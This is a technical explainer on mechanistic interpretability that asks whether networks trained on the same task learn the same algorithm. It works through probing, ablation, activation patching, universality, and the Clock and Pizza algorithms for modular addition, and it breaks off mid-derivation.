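# Whether different neural networks implement the same algorithm for the same task

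## What is being compared when two networks solve the same task?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. At each of many thousands of steps, the network computes answers for a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the answers are, and an optimisation procedure shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss. A number called the seed determines the starting weights and often the order of the examples, so two training runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights. Both networks may solve the task equally well, but whether they solve it in the same way is an open question in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a network's weights and internal activity how it computes its outputs.

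Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt to answer this question in *Convergent Learning*. They trained an image classifier four times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The four networks had nearly equal accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. Li and colleagues then recorded how strongly each unit (a single computing element, also called a neuron) responded to every test image, and matched each unit in one network to the unit in another whose responses correlated with it best. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The networks shared a core set of features, which are properties of the input that some part of a network responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle. Other features appeared in one network but had no counterpart in another.

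### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, or single numbers if the task is arithmetic. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out some rescaling steps, the total after two layers is

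*h*₂ = *h*₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂

where *h*₀ is the embedding and the other terms are the contributions of each layer's attention heads and MLP.

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a relevance score for each position, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes information from the positions in those proportions. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, commonly by setting negative values to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the token with the highest logit is the network's top prediction. An activation is the value that any of these parts takes on a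 particular input, so it changes with the input even though the weights are fixed after training.

Only some components may matter for a given task. A circuit is the subset that carries out the task, together with the connections between them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced circuits in an image classifier. They found, for example, a unit that responds to cars because its input comes from units that respond to windows in the upper part of an image patch and to wheels in the lower part.

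### Four levels of agreement

Two networks can match in their input-output behaviour, algorithm, circuit layout, or individual weights. These levels are easier to tell apart in ordinary computer programs than in networks.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a list of four whole numbers from 1 to 4 is a permutation, meaning that each number occurs exactly once. Of the 256 such lists, 24 are permutations. One program sorts the list and compares the result with 1, 2, 3, 4. Another reads the list from left to right, records each number, and answers "no" as soon as one repeats. Given 3, 1, 3, 2, the sorting program produces 1, 2, 3, 3 and finds a mismatch in the last place, while the duplicate search stops at the third entry. Four entries without a repeat must contain all four values, so the programs give the same answer on all 256 lists.

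The two programs therefore behave identically but use different algorithms. An algorithm here means the sequence of intermediate quantities computed between input and output. Only the sorting program produces a sorted list, and only the duplicate search keeps a record of the numbers already met. The difference affects the answers once inputs leave the agreed range. On 1, 2, 5, 7 the sorting program answers "no" and the duplicate search answers "yes", which testing on the original 256 lists could not have revealed. Barez and colleagues likewise worry that, of two trained models with identical behaviour, one may rely on features that hold up in new conditions and the other on shortcuts that fail.

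Two networks can sort with the same algorithm but different circuit layouts. One may sort in its second layer and the other in its fifth, or one may use a single attention head where the other divides the work among three. Individual weights are a finer level of comparison, but nearly useless on their own. Li and colleagues point out that reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, can change the number in every position without changing the function the network computes. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and a sensible comparison has to ignore the differences between them.

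Two networks with the same architecture and identical weights agree at every other level, but networks that behave identically may differ at any level beneath behaviour. When networks are only partly alike, comparing their activations cannot replace comparing their outputs. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared image classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small alterations to an image chosen to cause mistakes. On ImageNet, more robust models had more similar activations just before the final layer, but their predictions agreed less often. The disagreement came from the final classification layer, and retraining that layer brought the predictions closer together.

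Whether two systems share an algorithm also depends on how detailed the description is. Some sorting programs repeatedly swap neighbours, and others merge sorted halves. Both fit the description "sort, then compare", but they are different algorithms under any description that lists the intermediate arrangements. The same ambiguity arises with networks, where it is harder to spot.

### Correlation and intervention

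A trained network is a table of numbers that can't be read like a program, so researchers usually start with a hypothesis about some intermediate quantity and look for signs of it in the activations. The easiest way is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the quantity from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

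Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network to show that a probe can recover a value the network doesn't use. The network takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and returns their sum. One hidden unit holds *i* + *j*, another holds *i* + *j* + *k*, and a third holds *k*. The output copies the unit holding *i* + *j* + *k* and multiplies the other two by zero, so the unit holding *i* + *j* has no effect on the output. Because a probe still recovers *i* + *j* without error, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

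The problem also occurs in trained networks. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with a main verb in the past tense. Tense was constant, so it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did about as well on networks whose training data mixed the tenses. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, because accuracy was only 60 to 63 percent in networks that started with random vectors.

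Stronger evidence comes from changing an activation and watching the output. Ablation, the bluntest such change, removes a component, typically by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes ablations in 20 Italian language models, all recurrent networks trained with the same settings. Recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The task was grammatical gender agreement between separated words. The researchers silenced each model's 1,300 units one at a time, ranked them by the damage this caused, and then silenced the most damaging ones together. With three units silenced, mean performance in the two conditions with conflicting genders fell to 0.56 and 0.52, close to chance.

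Each model seems to concentrate the ability in very few units, which is a real similarity, but only in layout. Ablation shows where something important happens but reveals little about what the units compute, so the 20 models could still use different algorithms. Learning more requires examining the connections more closely. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), which examined a model of the same general type, found three units at the centre of a circuit for singular and plural agreement. Two of them store the number of the subject. The third tracks sentence structure, has the strongest connections to the memory controls of the other two, and appears to signal when to store and release the number.

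Ablation can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activation usually carries many pieces of information and that ablation destroys them all. Some language models also contain backup heads, which do little until a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. In one case the paper cites, the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so the ablated component looked much less important than it was.

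An interchange intervention is more selective. It replaces an activation with the value that the same activation takes on a different input. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that some location in the network holds *x* + *y*, to which the network later adds *z*. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and save the activation at that location. If the hypothesis is right, it stands for 9.
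2. Run the network on 1, 2, 3, which would normally give 6, but overwrite the location with the saved activation.
3. Compare the output with the prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

In the network built to fool the probe, the same swap at the *i* + *j* unit leaves the output at 6, which immediately rules out the false hypothesis.

One successful swap is weak evidence, however, because with these inputs the output would also be 12 if the location held *y* + *z* or *x* + *z*. This happens because each number in the saved run is three more than its counterpart. Saving the activation from a run on 4, 7, 9 instead would distinguish the three possibilities, since the output should then be 14 for *x* + *y*, 17 for *y* + *z* and 15 for *x* + *z*. Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs, which for three digits from 0 to 9 means a million swaps. *Causal Abstraction* (2023)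 develops the idea into a general theory, which can be the starting point for formal tests of whether a network implements a given algorithm.

In language models, the technique is usually called activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run both prompts, then rerun the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the sentence names. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model represents the language and could miss the mechanism for recalling facts.

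The direction of the swap also matters. Copying activations from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows which are necessary to maintain it. Swapping one component at a time can miss components that matter, because restoring one has no effect if the behaviour needs two at once, and breaking one has no effect if either of two is enough. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies a further limit of single swaps in an idealised case. When the connections between components are linear apart from a constant, these swaps miss 30 percent of the dimensions of one broad class of possible interactions between two sites, and 71.4 percent with five sites. An interchange intervention is better evidence than a probe, but several algorithms can still fit the results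 of a handful of them.

### Strong and weak universality

Olah and colleagues proposed, as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called this universality, the name now in use, and noted that earlier work had suggested the same idea under the name convergent learning. They had found units that respond to curves, and others that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four different image architectures, but they described this evidence as anecdotal. They also doubted that correlations like those of Li and colleagues could establish universality, since a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures and still be different features. Better evidence would be to find the same features over several layers of many models, with the same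 pattern of weights between them.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish strong and weak versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality holds that all models with similar training learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality holds that models share underlying principles, but that each implements them with its own somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. On the permutation task, strong universality would mean that every network sorts its list by the same series of swaps, while weak universality would allow some networks to sort by swapping neighbours and others by merging. Neither version requires matching weights. The paper's experiments, on small networks that learn group multiplication, favoured the weak version.

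Researchers use "weak" and "strong" universality in different ways. Barez and colleagues apply "weak" to convergence on the same algorithms and "strong" to convergence on the same internal representations as well. By this definition, two networks that run the same algorithm but encode its quantities differently fully satisfy weak universality. Chughtai and colleagues' division is more useful for comparing circuits because it allows for networks that learn different solutions from the same family.

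The answer determines how far researchers can assume that a mechanism found in one model exists in another. Much of the detailed work in the field studies networks small enough to analyse by hand, and Chughtai and colleagues argue that its specific findings will carry over to the large models in practical use only if universality holds. If it fails, they would focus on automated methods that can analyse each large model directly. According to Olah and colleagues, the strongest form of universality would let researchers compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in every new model. If universality were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these did not change every year. Under weak universality, which lies between these extremes, a researcher who knows the family of solutions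 has far fewer possibilities to check but still has to analyse each new model to find out which of them it learned.

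## How do small networks learn modular addition?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number *p*, called the modulus. To compute it, add two numbers, divide by *p* and keep the remainder. On a clock face, where *p* = 12, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). The task suits a comparison of algorithms because researchers can test a trained network on every possible input. Each of the two numbers runs from 0 to *p* − 1, so there are only *p*² pairs. In 2023, two research groups analyzed small transformers trained on this task and described two different methods for computing the answer.

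In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible questions for *p* = 113. The network had vectors of 128 numbers, four attention heads and an MLP layer with 512 neurons. Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the input indicated that 7 follows 6. The network fitted its training examples within about 1,400 passes through the data, but it failed on the other questions until roughly the 10,000th pass, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. A network that had only memorised its examples could not have answered the other questions this accurately, so the weights had to contain some general method.

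### Numbers on a circle

The method starts in the embedding table. After training, the vector for a number *a* contains a pair of coordinates close to

(cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)), with *w* = 2π*k*/*p*

which is a point on a circle at angle *wa*. The whole number *k* is the frequency, and it fixes how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. With *p* = 12 and *k* = 1, each step is 30 degrees, as on a clock face. With *k* = 5, each step is 150 degrees, so the same twelve points appear in a different order. A vector of 128 numbers has room for several such circles at once. Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies of noticeable size in the embedding, out of 56 possible ones, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

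If numbers are represented as points on a circle, a full turn leads back to the start, so wrapping around needs no separate step. The network still has to get from the points for two numbers to the point for their sum.

### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues called their answer Fourier multiplication, but most later papers call it the Clock algorithm. The network adds the two angles. It cannot do so directly, because it has only the cosines and sines of the angles, but two school identities give the cosine and sine of the sum:

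cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The last matrices then compare this point with the point for every candidate answer *c*. They multiply matching coordinates and add the results, and a third identity simplifies the total:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

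This is one frequency's contribution to the logit for *c*. It reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* equals *a* + *b* (mod *p*).

To add 8 + 6 on the 12-hour clock, start with their angles measured from 0, which are 240 degrees for 8 and 180 degrees for 6. Their coordinates are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). The first two identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the point at 60 degrees, the position of 2. Adding the angles directly gives the same result, since 240 + 180 = 420 degrees, or 60 degrees past a full turn. The logit for 2 is 1, the logits for its neighbours 1 and 3 are 0.87, and the logit for 8, which is opposite 2 on the circle, is −1.

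The identities require products of a quantity that depends on *a* and one that depends on *b*. Most of a transformer's operations only add and rescale, but attention multiplies: it scales the copied information by a proportion that itself depends on the input. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the proportion of attention on the first number was close to

0.5 + γ[cos(*w*(*a* + θ)) − cos(*w*(*b* + θ))]

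where γ and θ are constants for each head. Two heads multiplied this wave by sines and cosines of the same frequency, which yields the products in the identities. The other two heads together just made the circles larger.

With only one frequency, the network could barely distinguish the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, but frequency 35 rules it out with a score of −0.990. A candidate that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961) but gets −0.56 at frequency 52. When the network adds the waves, only the correct answer is at a peak of every wave.

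Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosine waves explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits across all 1.4 million combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss a lot, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using sines and cosines of a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3 percent.

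They then trained four more networks that differed only in their seed. All four used the Clock algorithm, but with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Networks with other moduli, more training data or a second layer also used some version of the algorithm. Up to this point, modular addition looked like a clear case of weak universality, in which networks share one family of solutions but the choice of frequencies is arbitrary.

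### The Pizza algorithm

To test what happens when attention can't multiply, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers with *p* = 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*. In some of them, they fixed the attention so that each head always gave both numbers equal weight. The MLP layer then received little more than the sum of the two embeddings. The networks with fixed attention still learned the task perfectly, and their embeddings formed circles.

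Adding two points on a circle and halving the result gives their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. Its position follows from two more identities:

cos *x* + cos *y* = 2cos((*x* − *y*)/2)cos((*x* + *y*)/2)

sin *x* + sin *y* = 2cos((*x* − *y*)/2)sin((*x* + *y*)/2)

With *x* = *wa* and *y* = *wb*, the midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The second factor points in a direction with half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double that angle. The first factor moves the midpoint towards the centre when the two numbers lie far apart on the circle. It can also be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling the angle makes the sign irrelevant, because a half turn becomes a full turn. On the clock face, for example, 5 + 7 and 11 + 1 both make 0. The midpoint of the first pair lies at 180 degrees and the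 midpoint of the second at 0 degrees, and both angles double to 0.

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre. The region closest to that line is two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

For 8 + 6, the midpoint of (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at 210 degrees, 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210 degrees gives 420, or 60 after subtracting a full turn, which is again the position of 2.

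Doubling the angle requires a nonlinear step, and absolute values are enough. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos(2*t*) for every angle *t*. An MLP layer can easily compute absolute values because its usual nonlinear function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero, so |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). In the example, subtracting the absolute values of the midpoint's coordinates gives 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32 as the new first coordinate. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.61 as the second. The resulting point lies at about 63 degrees instead of exactly 60, but it is still much closer to 2 than to any other hour.

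Reading off the answer works as in the Clock algorithm, and the logit for *c* is approximately

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The Clock formula lacks the first factor. For 8 + 6, that factor is 0.87, so the correct answer gets a logit of 0.87 instead of 1.

### Opposite pairs

The extra factor is a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 lie opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9. The three pairs have different sums (8, 10 and 0) but the same midpoint, so no later step can distinguish the sums. With an odd modulus such as 59, no pair is exactly opposite, but some are close enough that the correct logit is almost zero.

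Using several frequencies helps here too, but for a different reason than in the Clock algorithm. Numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The study's main constant-attention network had circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. If the inputs differ by 26, the factor |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| is 0.03 on the first circle, but 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third.

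Zhong and colleagues measured the effect by keeping only the embedding's largest principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. Each circle takes up two components. With one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy was 32.8 percent, and it fell to zero for particular differences between the inputs, as the formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 percent, while a network with ordinary attention reached 100 percent.

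The constant-attention network also contained a second remedy. Each of its three main circles had a companion circle with steps twice as large. On a clock face with steps of 60 degrees instead of 30, 1 and 7 fall on the same point, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible. The companion adds −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*))cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) to the logit, where *w* is the angle of one step on the main circle. This term favours the correct answer most strongly when the main circle fails. The companions did little in the trained network, which still had an accuracy of 99.7 percent without them. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they form early and that weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks weights, later removes them.

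### How to tell the two apart

Because both methods give correct answers, Zhong and colleagues needed measures that look past accuracy. They defined two.

Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in the embedding of *a* and in the embedding of *b*. If a network uses only the sum of the embeddings, as in the Pizza algorithm, the same small change to either embedding has the same effect. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the coordinates of the other, so the responses generally differ. The measure is the average cosine similarity between the two responses, where 100 percent means they always point in the same direction. It was 99.37 percent for the constant-attention network and 33.36 percent for the one with ordinary attention.

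Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs, *a* − *b*. When *c* = *a* + *b*, the Clock formula reduces to 1, and the Pizza formula reduces to |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which depends on that difference. The metric is the average standard deviation of the correct logit among input pairs with the same difference, divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. A value of 0 means that the difference completely determines the logit. The constant-attention network had a value of 0.17, and the other had a value of 0.85.

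A more direct test compared the formulas with the networks' output. Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the three circles in the constant-attention network and examined all 205,379 logits. For each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 percent. The ordinary network was a less tidy match, because after isolation its correct logits varied with *a* + *b*, which the Clock formula does not predict. The researchers suspect that the last step, reading off the answer, works imperfectly with a single circle.

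The two measures are better at identifying a Pizza network than a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that placed the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. These networks had no attention, which a Clock network uses to multiply, yet they tended to have very high distance irrelevance. A high value therefore shows only that the correct logit hardly depends on the difference between the inputs, and several mechanisms could produce that result. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses the measure, and reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for modular addition with *p* = 31, whatever the seed or learning rule. These are far above 0.6, the cut-off below which a network counts as Pizza.

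### From constant to ordinary attention

Comparing two networks cannot show where one method gives way to the other. Zhong and colleagues therefore introduced a setting called the attention rate, α, which blends the two designs. Each head uses the pattern

α*M* + (1 − α)*J*

where *M* is the attention pattern that the network learns and *J* is a constant pattern of ones. At α = 0 attention is constant, and at α = 1 it is ordinary. They trained many one-layer networks with randomly chosen attention rates, first with vectors of 128 numbers and then with widths between 32 and 512.

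Among the networks with circular embeddings, most with a low attention rate showed features of the Pizza algorithm, while most with a high rate showed features of the Clock. The change was fairly sharp. It happened at a higher attention rate in wider networks, and the boundary was almost a straight line when attention rate was plotted against width. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention, because each attention weight is a single number regardless of width.

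If that trend continued, a wide enough network should sometimes learn the Pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues tried a width of 1,024 and, after several attempts, obtained one such network, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 percent. Constant attention is therefore not required for the Pizza algorithm, though one example is too few to estimate how common such networks are. Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm with every seed, but their one-layer networks all had the same width, and at that width Zhong and colleagues' networks with ordinary attention also favoured the Clock. The earlier result may therefore not hold for wider networks.

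A network could use some of its circles in one way and some in the other, and Zhong and colleagues think such hybrids are likely near the boundary between the two. They also followed one network with ordinary attention through training and saw an early Pizza-like pattern in its logits that gradually faded.

### Networks that fit neither description

The phase diagram includes only networks with circular embeddings, which were a minority. To select them, Zhong and colleagues measured how closely each of the first four principal components of the embedding follows a single wave, and required a score of at least 99.5 percent. Of the one-layer networks, 34.31 percent passed, compared with 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 percent of those with two, three and four layers. All the networks in the count, whether or not they passed, answered every validation question correctly.

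The rest had embeddings that looked like lines or like looping curves called Lissajous figures. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to later work, so the study establishes the Clock and the Pizza as the main methods among networks with circular embeddings but does not settle how most of its networks do modular addition.

Networks that fail the test do not necessarily all contain a third algorithm. Plotting two waves of different frequencies against each other produces a Lissajous figure, so one can appear when the two plotted principal components belong to different circles. Principal components can also blend two circles of similar size, which would lower a network's score even though its circles are intact. The test works well for collecting clean examples, but failing it is weak evidence of a different method.

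### How an MLP layer doubles an angle

Both studies showed what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, and Zhong and colleagues listed the weights of one small example, but neither study explained in general how hundreds of neurons combine to double an angle. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this for networks with constant attention and *p* = 59.

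Nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency, and at that frequency it has two phases, angles that shift a wave along. The input phase φ determines which midpoint directions activate the neuron, and the output phase determines which answers' logits it raises. In the main network, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to midpoints at 210 degrees adds most to the logit of the answer at 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 on the clock face.

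A single neuron is a crude guide, because it responds to every midpoint within 90 degrees of its preferred direction. But the phases of the neurons are spread around the whole circle, and their errors largely cancel. Leaving aside the length of the midpoint, a neuron with phase φ contributes

ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] × cos(*wc* + 2φ)

to the logit for *c*. Adding up many neurons with evenly spaced phases approximates the area under this curve as φ goes once around the circle, in the same way that a row of narrow rectangles approximates the area under a graph. Mathematicians call this numerical integration. The exact area follows in four steps:

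1. Replace φ by θ = φ + *w*(*a* + *b*)/2. The first factor becomes ReLU(cos θ) and the second becomes cos(2θ − *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).
2. Drop the part of the circle where cos θ is negative, since ReLU makes it zero. This leaves θ between −90 and 90 degrees.
3. Expand the second factor into cos(2θ)cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + sin(2θ)sin(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The sine term contributes nothing, because its values for θ and −θ cancel.
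4. Integrate what is left. The area under cos θ cos(2θ) over this range is 2/3, so the total is (2/3)cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

This is the wave the network needs to pick out the answer. The result is the same if the midpoint points the opposite way, because shifting φ by a half turn shifts 2φ by a full turn. This is why the Pizza formula contains an absolute value.

The real network has a limited number of neurons, and their phases are not perfectly evenly spaced. For one frequency, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged about 3 degrees and varied a good deal. Even so, the approximation error for the main network's four frequencies was only 3 to 5 percent of the average size of the integral. Yip and colleagues also used their account to prove limits on the error without running the network on every input. These limits were much looser, at 48 to 70 percent, but a description that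 left out the layer's structure would have given no useful limit.

The pattern was common across seeds but not universal. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. Of those 100, 78 showed a close doubling of phase at all their frequencies, and 54 had roughly even phases. The error was below 10 percent for 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a related account of two-layer networks, in which neurons with aligned phases together act something like a majority vote.

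Yip and colleagues also got a puzzling result when they fitted both logit formulas to the complete output of their constant-attention network. The Clock formula fit better, with an *R*² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86 for the Pizza formula. When they kept only the part of the output that comes from the absolute value in ReLU, the Pizza formula fit better, with 0.99 against 0.85 for the Clock.

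The difference comes from a weaker second frequency in most neurons, which is double the first. It contributes a term to the logit proportional to −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*))cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), the same expression as for the companion circles that Zhong and colleagues found. This term strengthens the correct answer for nearly opposite inputs, making the logits more even, like those of a Clock. Isolating a single circle removes the second frequency from the embedding, which probably explains why the Pizza formula did so much better in the earlier test. A network can therefore average its inputs like a Pizza and still produce the output of a Clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later argued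 that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm.

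## Are the Clock and the Pizza really two algorithms?

On a single circle, the Clock multiplies coordinates to get the point for *a* + *b*, while the Pizza averages the two input points and doubles the angle. McCracken and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, two overlapping teams, argue that this difference does not separate trained networks into two groups. They measure what the first MLP layer receives, which could show that networks with ordinary attention do not multiply in the way the Clock requires. They also give a more abstract description of modular addition that fits both methods.

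### Waves in the first layer

McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers and examined each neuron's value just before ReLU. In the first layer, nearly every neuron was close to

cos(*wa* + φ₁) + cos(*wb* + φ₂)

where *w* is 2π*f*/*p* for a frequency *f*, and the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves. The researchers call this a simple neuron. It adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* and contains no product of the two, although the Clock algorithm needs such products.

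Neurons with different frequencies look different when plotted, so the team reordered the inputs. For a neuron with *f* = 17 and *p* = 59, they would read its values at 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on. Since 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 (mod 59), each step of seven moves the wave forward by one fifty-ninth of a turn, and the neuron traces a single smooth wave. After this reordering, one neuron from an MLP, one from Zhong and colleagues' published Pizza network and one from their Clock network all showed the same kind of curve.

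McCracken and colleagues also tested whether the networks still worked when the fitted waves replaced the neurons. They trained ten networks for every combination of learning rate and weight decay on a large grid, and all ten kept perfect accuracy over much of the grid. In transformers with several layers, the later layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. So the multiplication does happen, but mostly after the first ReLU.

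### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The more abstract description starts from an old result in number theory. The Chinese Remainder Theorem splits a calculation with a large modulus into independent calculations with smaller ones, provided that the smaller moduli share no factors. On a 12-hour clock, 12 = 3 × 4. To add 8 + 6:

1. Work modulo 3. The remainders of 8 and 6 are 2 and 0, so the answer has remainder 2 and must be 2, 5, 8 or 11.
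2. Work modulo 4. The remainders are 0 and 2, so the answer again has remainder 2 and must be 2, 6 or 10.
3. Take the only number on both lists, which is 2.

Each list is a coset, here a set of numbers that share a remainder. The theorem cannot split a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, because its only factors are 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the idea of a coset, and illustrate the change with the moduli 66 and 67. With *p* = 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same height at 0, 6, 12 and 18. With *p* = 67, the heights at those numbers are 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961. The numbers no longer form a coset, but a neuron responds to them almost identically. An approximate coset is a run of numbers like these, each a fixed step from the next.

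In this account, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and the network adds up the evidence from several frequencies until one candidate stands out. McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies this takes. If a network picks *m* frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct logit beats every other by more than δ*m*, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *p* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

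Setting ρ to one half and δ to about 0.156 reduces the condition to *m* > ln *p*. The minimum is then five frequencies for *p* = 113, the number that Nanda and colleagues found in use, and only nine for *p* = 4,013. The derivation is labeled a theorem but is partly heuristic, because it assumes that all frequencies contribute equally and uses an approximation to the cosine that the researchers call "quite bad" for some values. Still, the number of frequencies in their trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in MLPs with one hidden layer and no embedding table, which used about *p*/2. Adding either an embedding table or a second layer sharply reduced the number, and the team does not know why.

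The comparison with the exact theorem is looser. In 5,000 networks trained with *p* = 66, every architecture favoured frequencies that divide the modulus and so give exact cosets. But McCracken and colleagues report that networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that fit no coset, and that neurons with either kind of frequency behaved alike. Their definition of an approximate coset also excludes little. For *p* = 59, a wave centred on one number is positive on 29 of the 59 numbers, and all 29 count as an approximate coset. They acknowledge that any neuron computing a wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so the evidence for the theorem is the evidence for simple neurons.

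A larger problem with using this description to merge the Clock and the Pizza is that it mainly concerns how a network combines several frequencies. The two methods never differed on that, since both add up one wave per frequency. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a procedure for exploring a set of linked points that programmers can write with different data structures. They accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could carry out the abstract algorithm.

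### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues address the disputed step directly. They group all first-layer neurons with the same frequency and ask what those neurons jointly represent. The answer depends on the two phases. Expanding the formula for a simple neuron gives

cos φ₁ cos(*wa*) − sin φ₁ sin(*wa*) + cos φ₂ cos(*wb*) − sin φ₂ sin(*wb*)

If each neuron has equal phases, φ₁ = φ₂ = φ, the terms combine into

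cos φ (cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*)) − sin φ (sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*))

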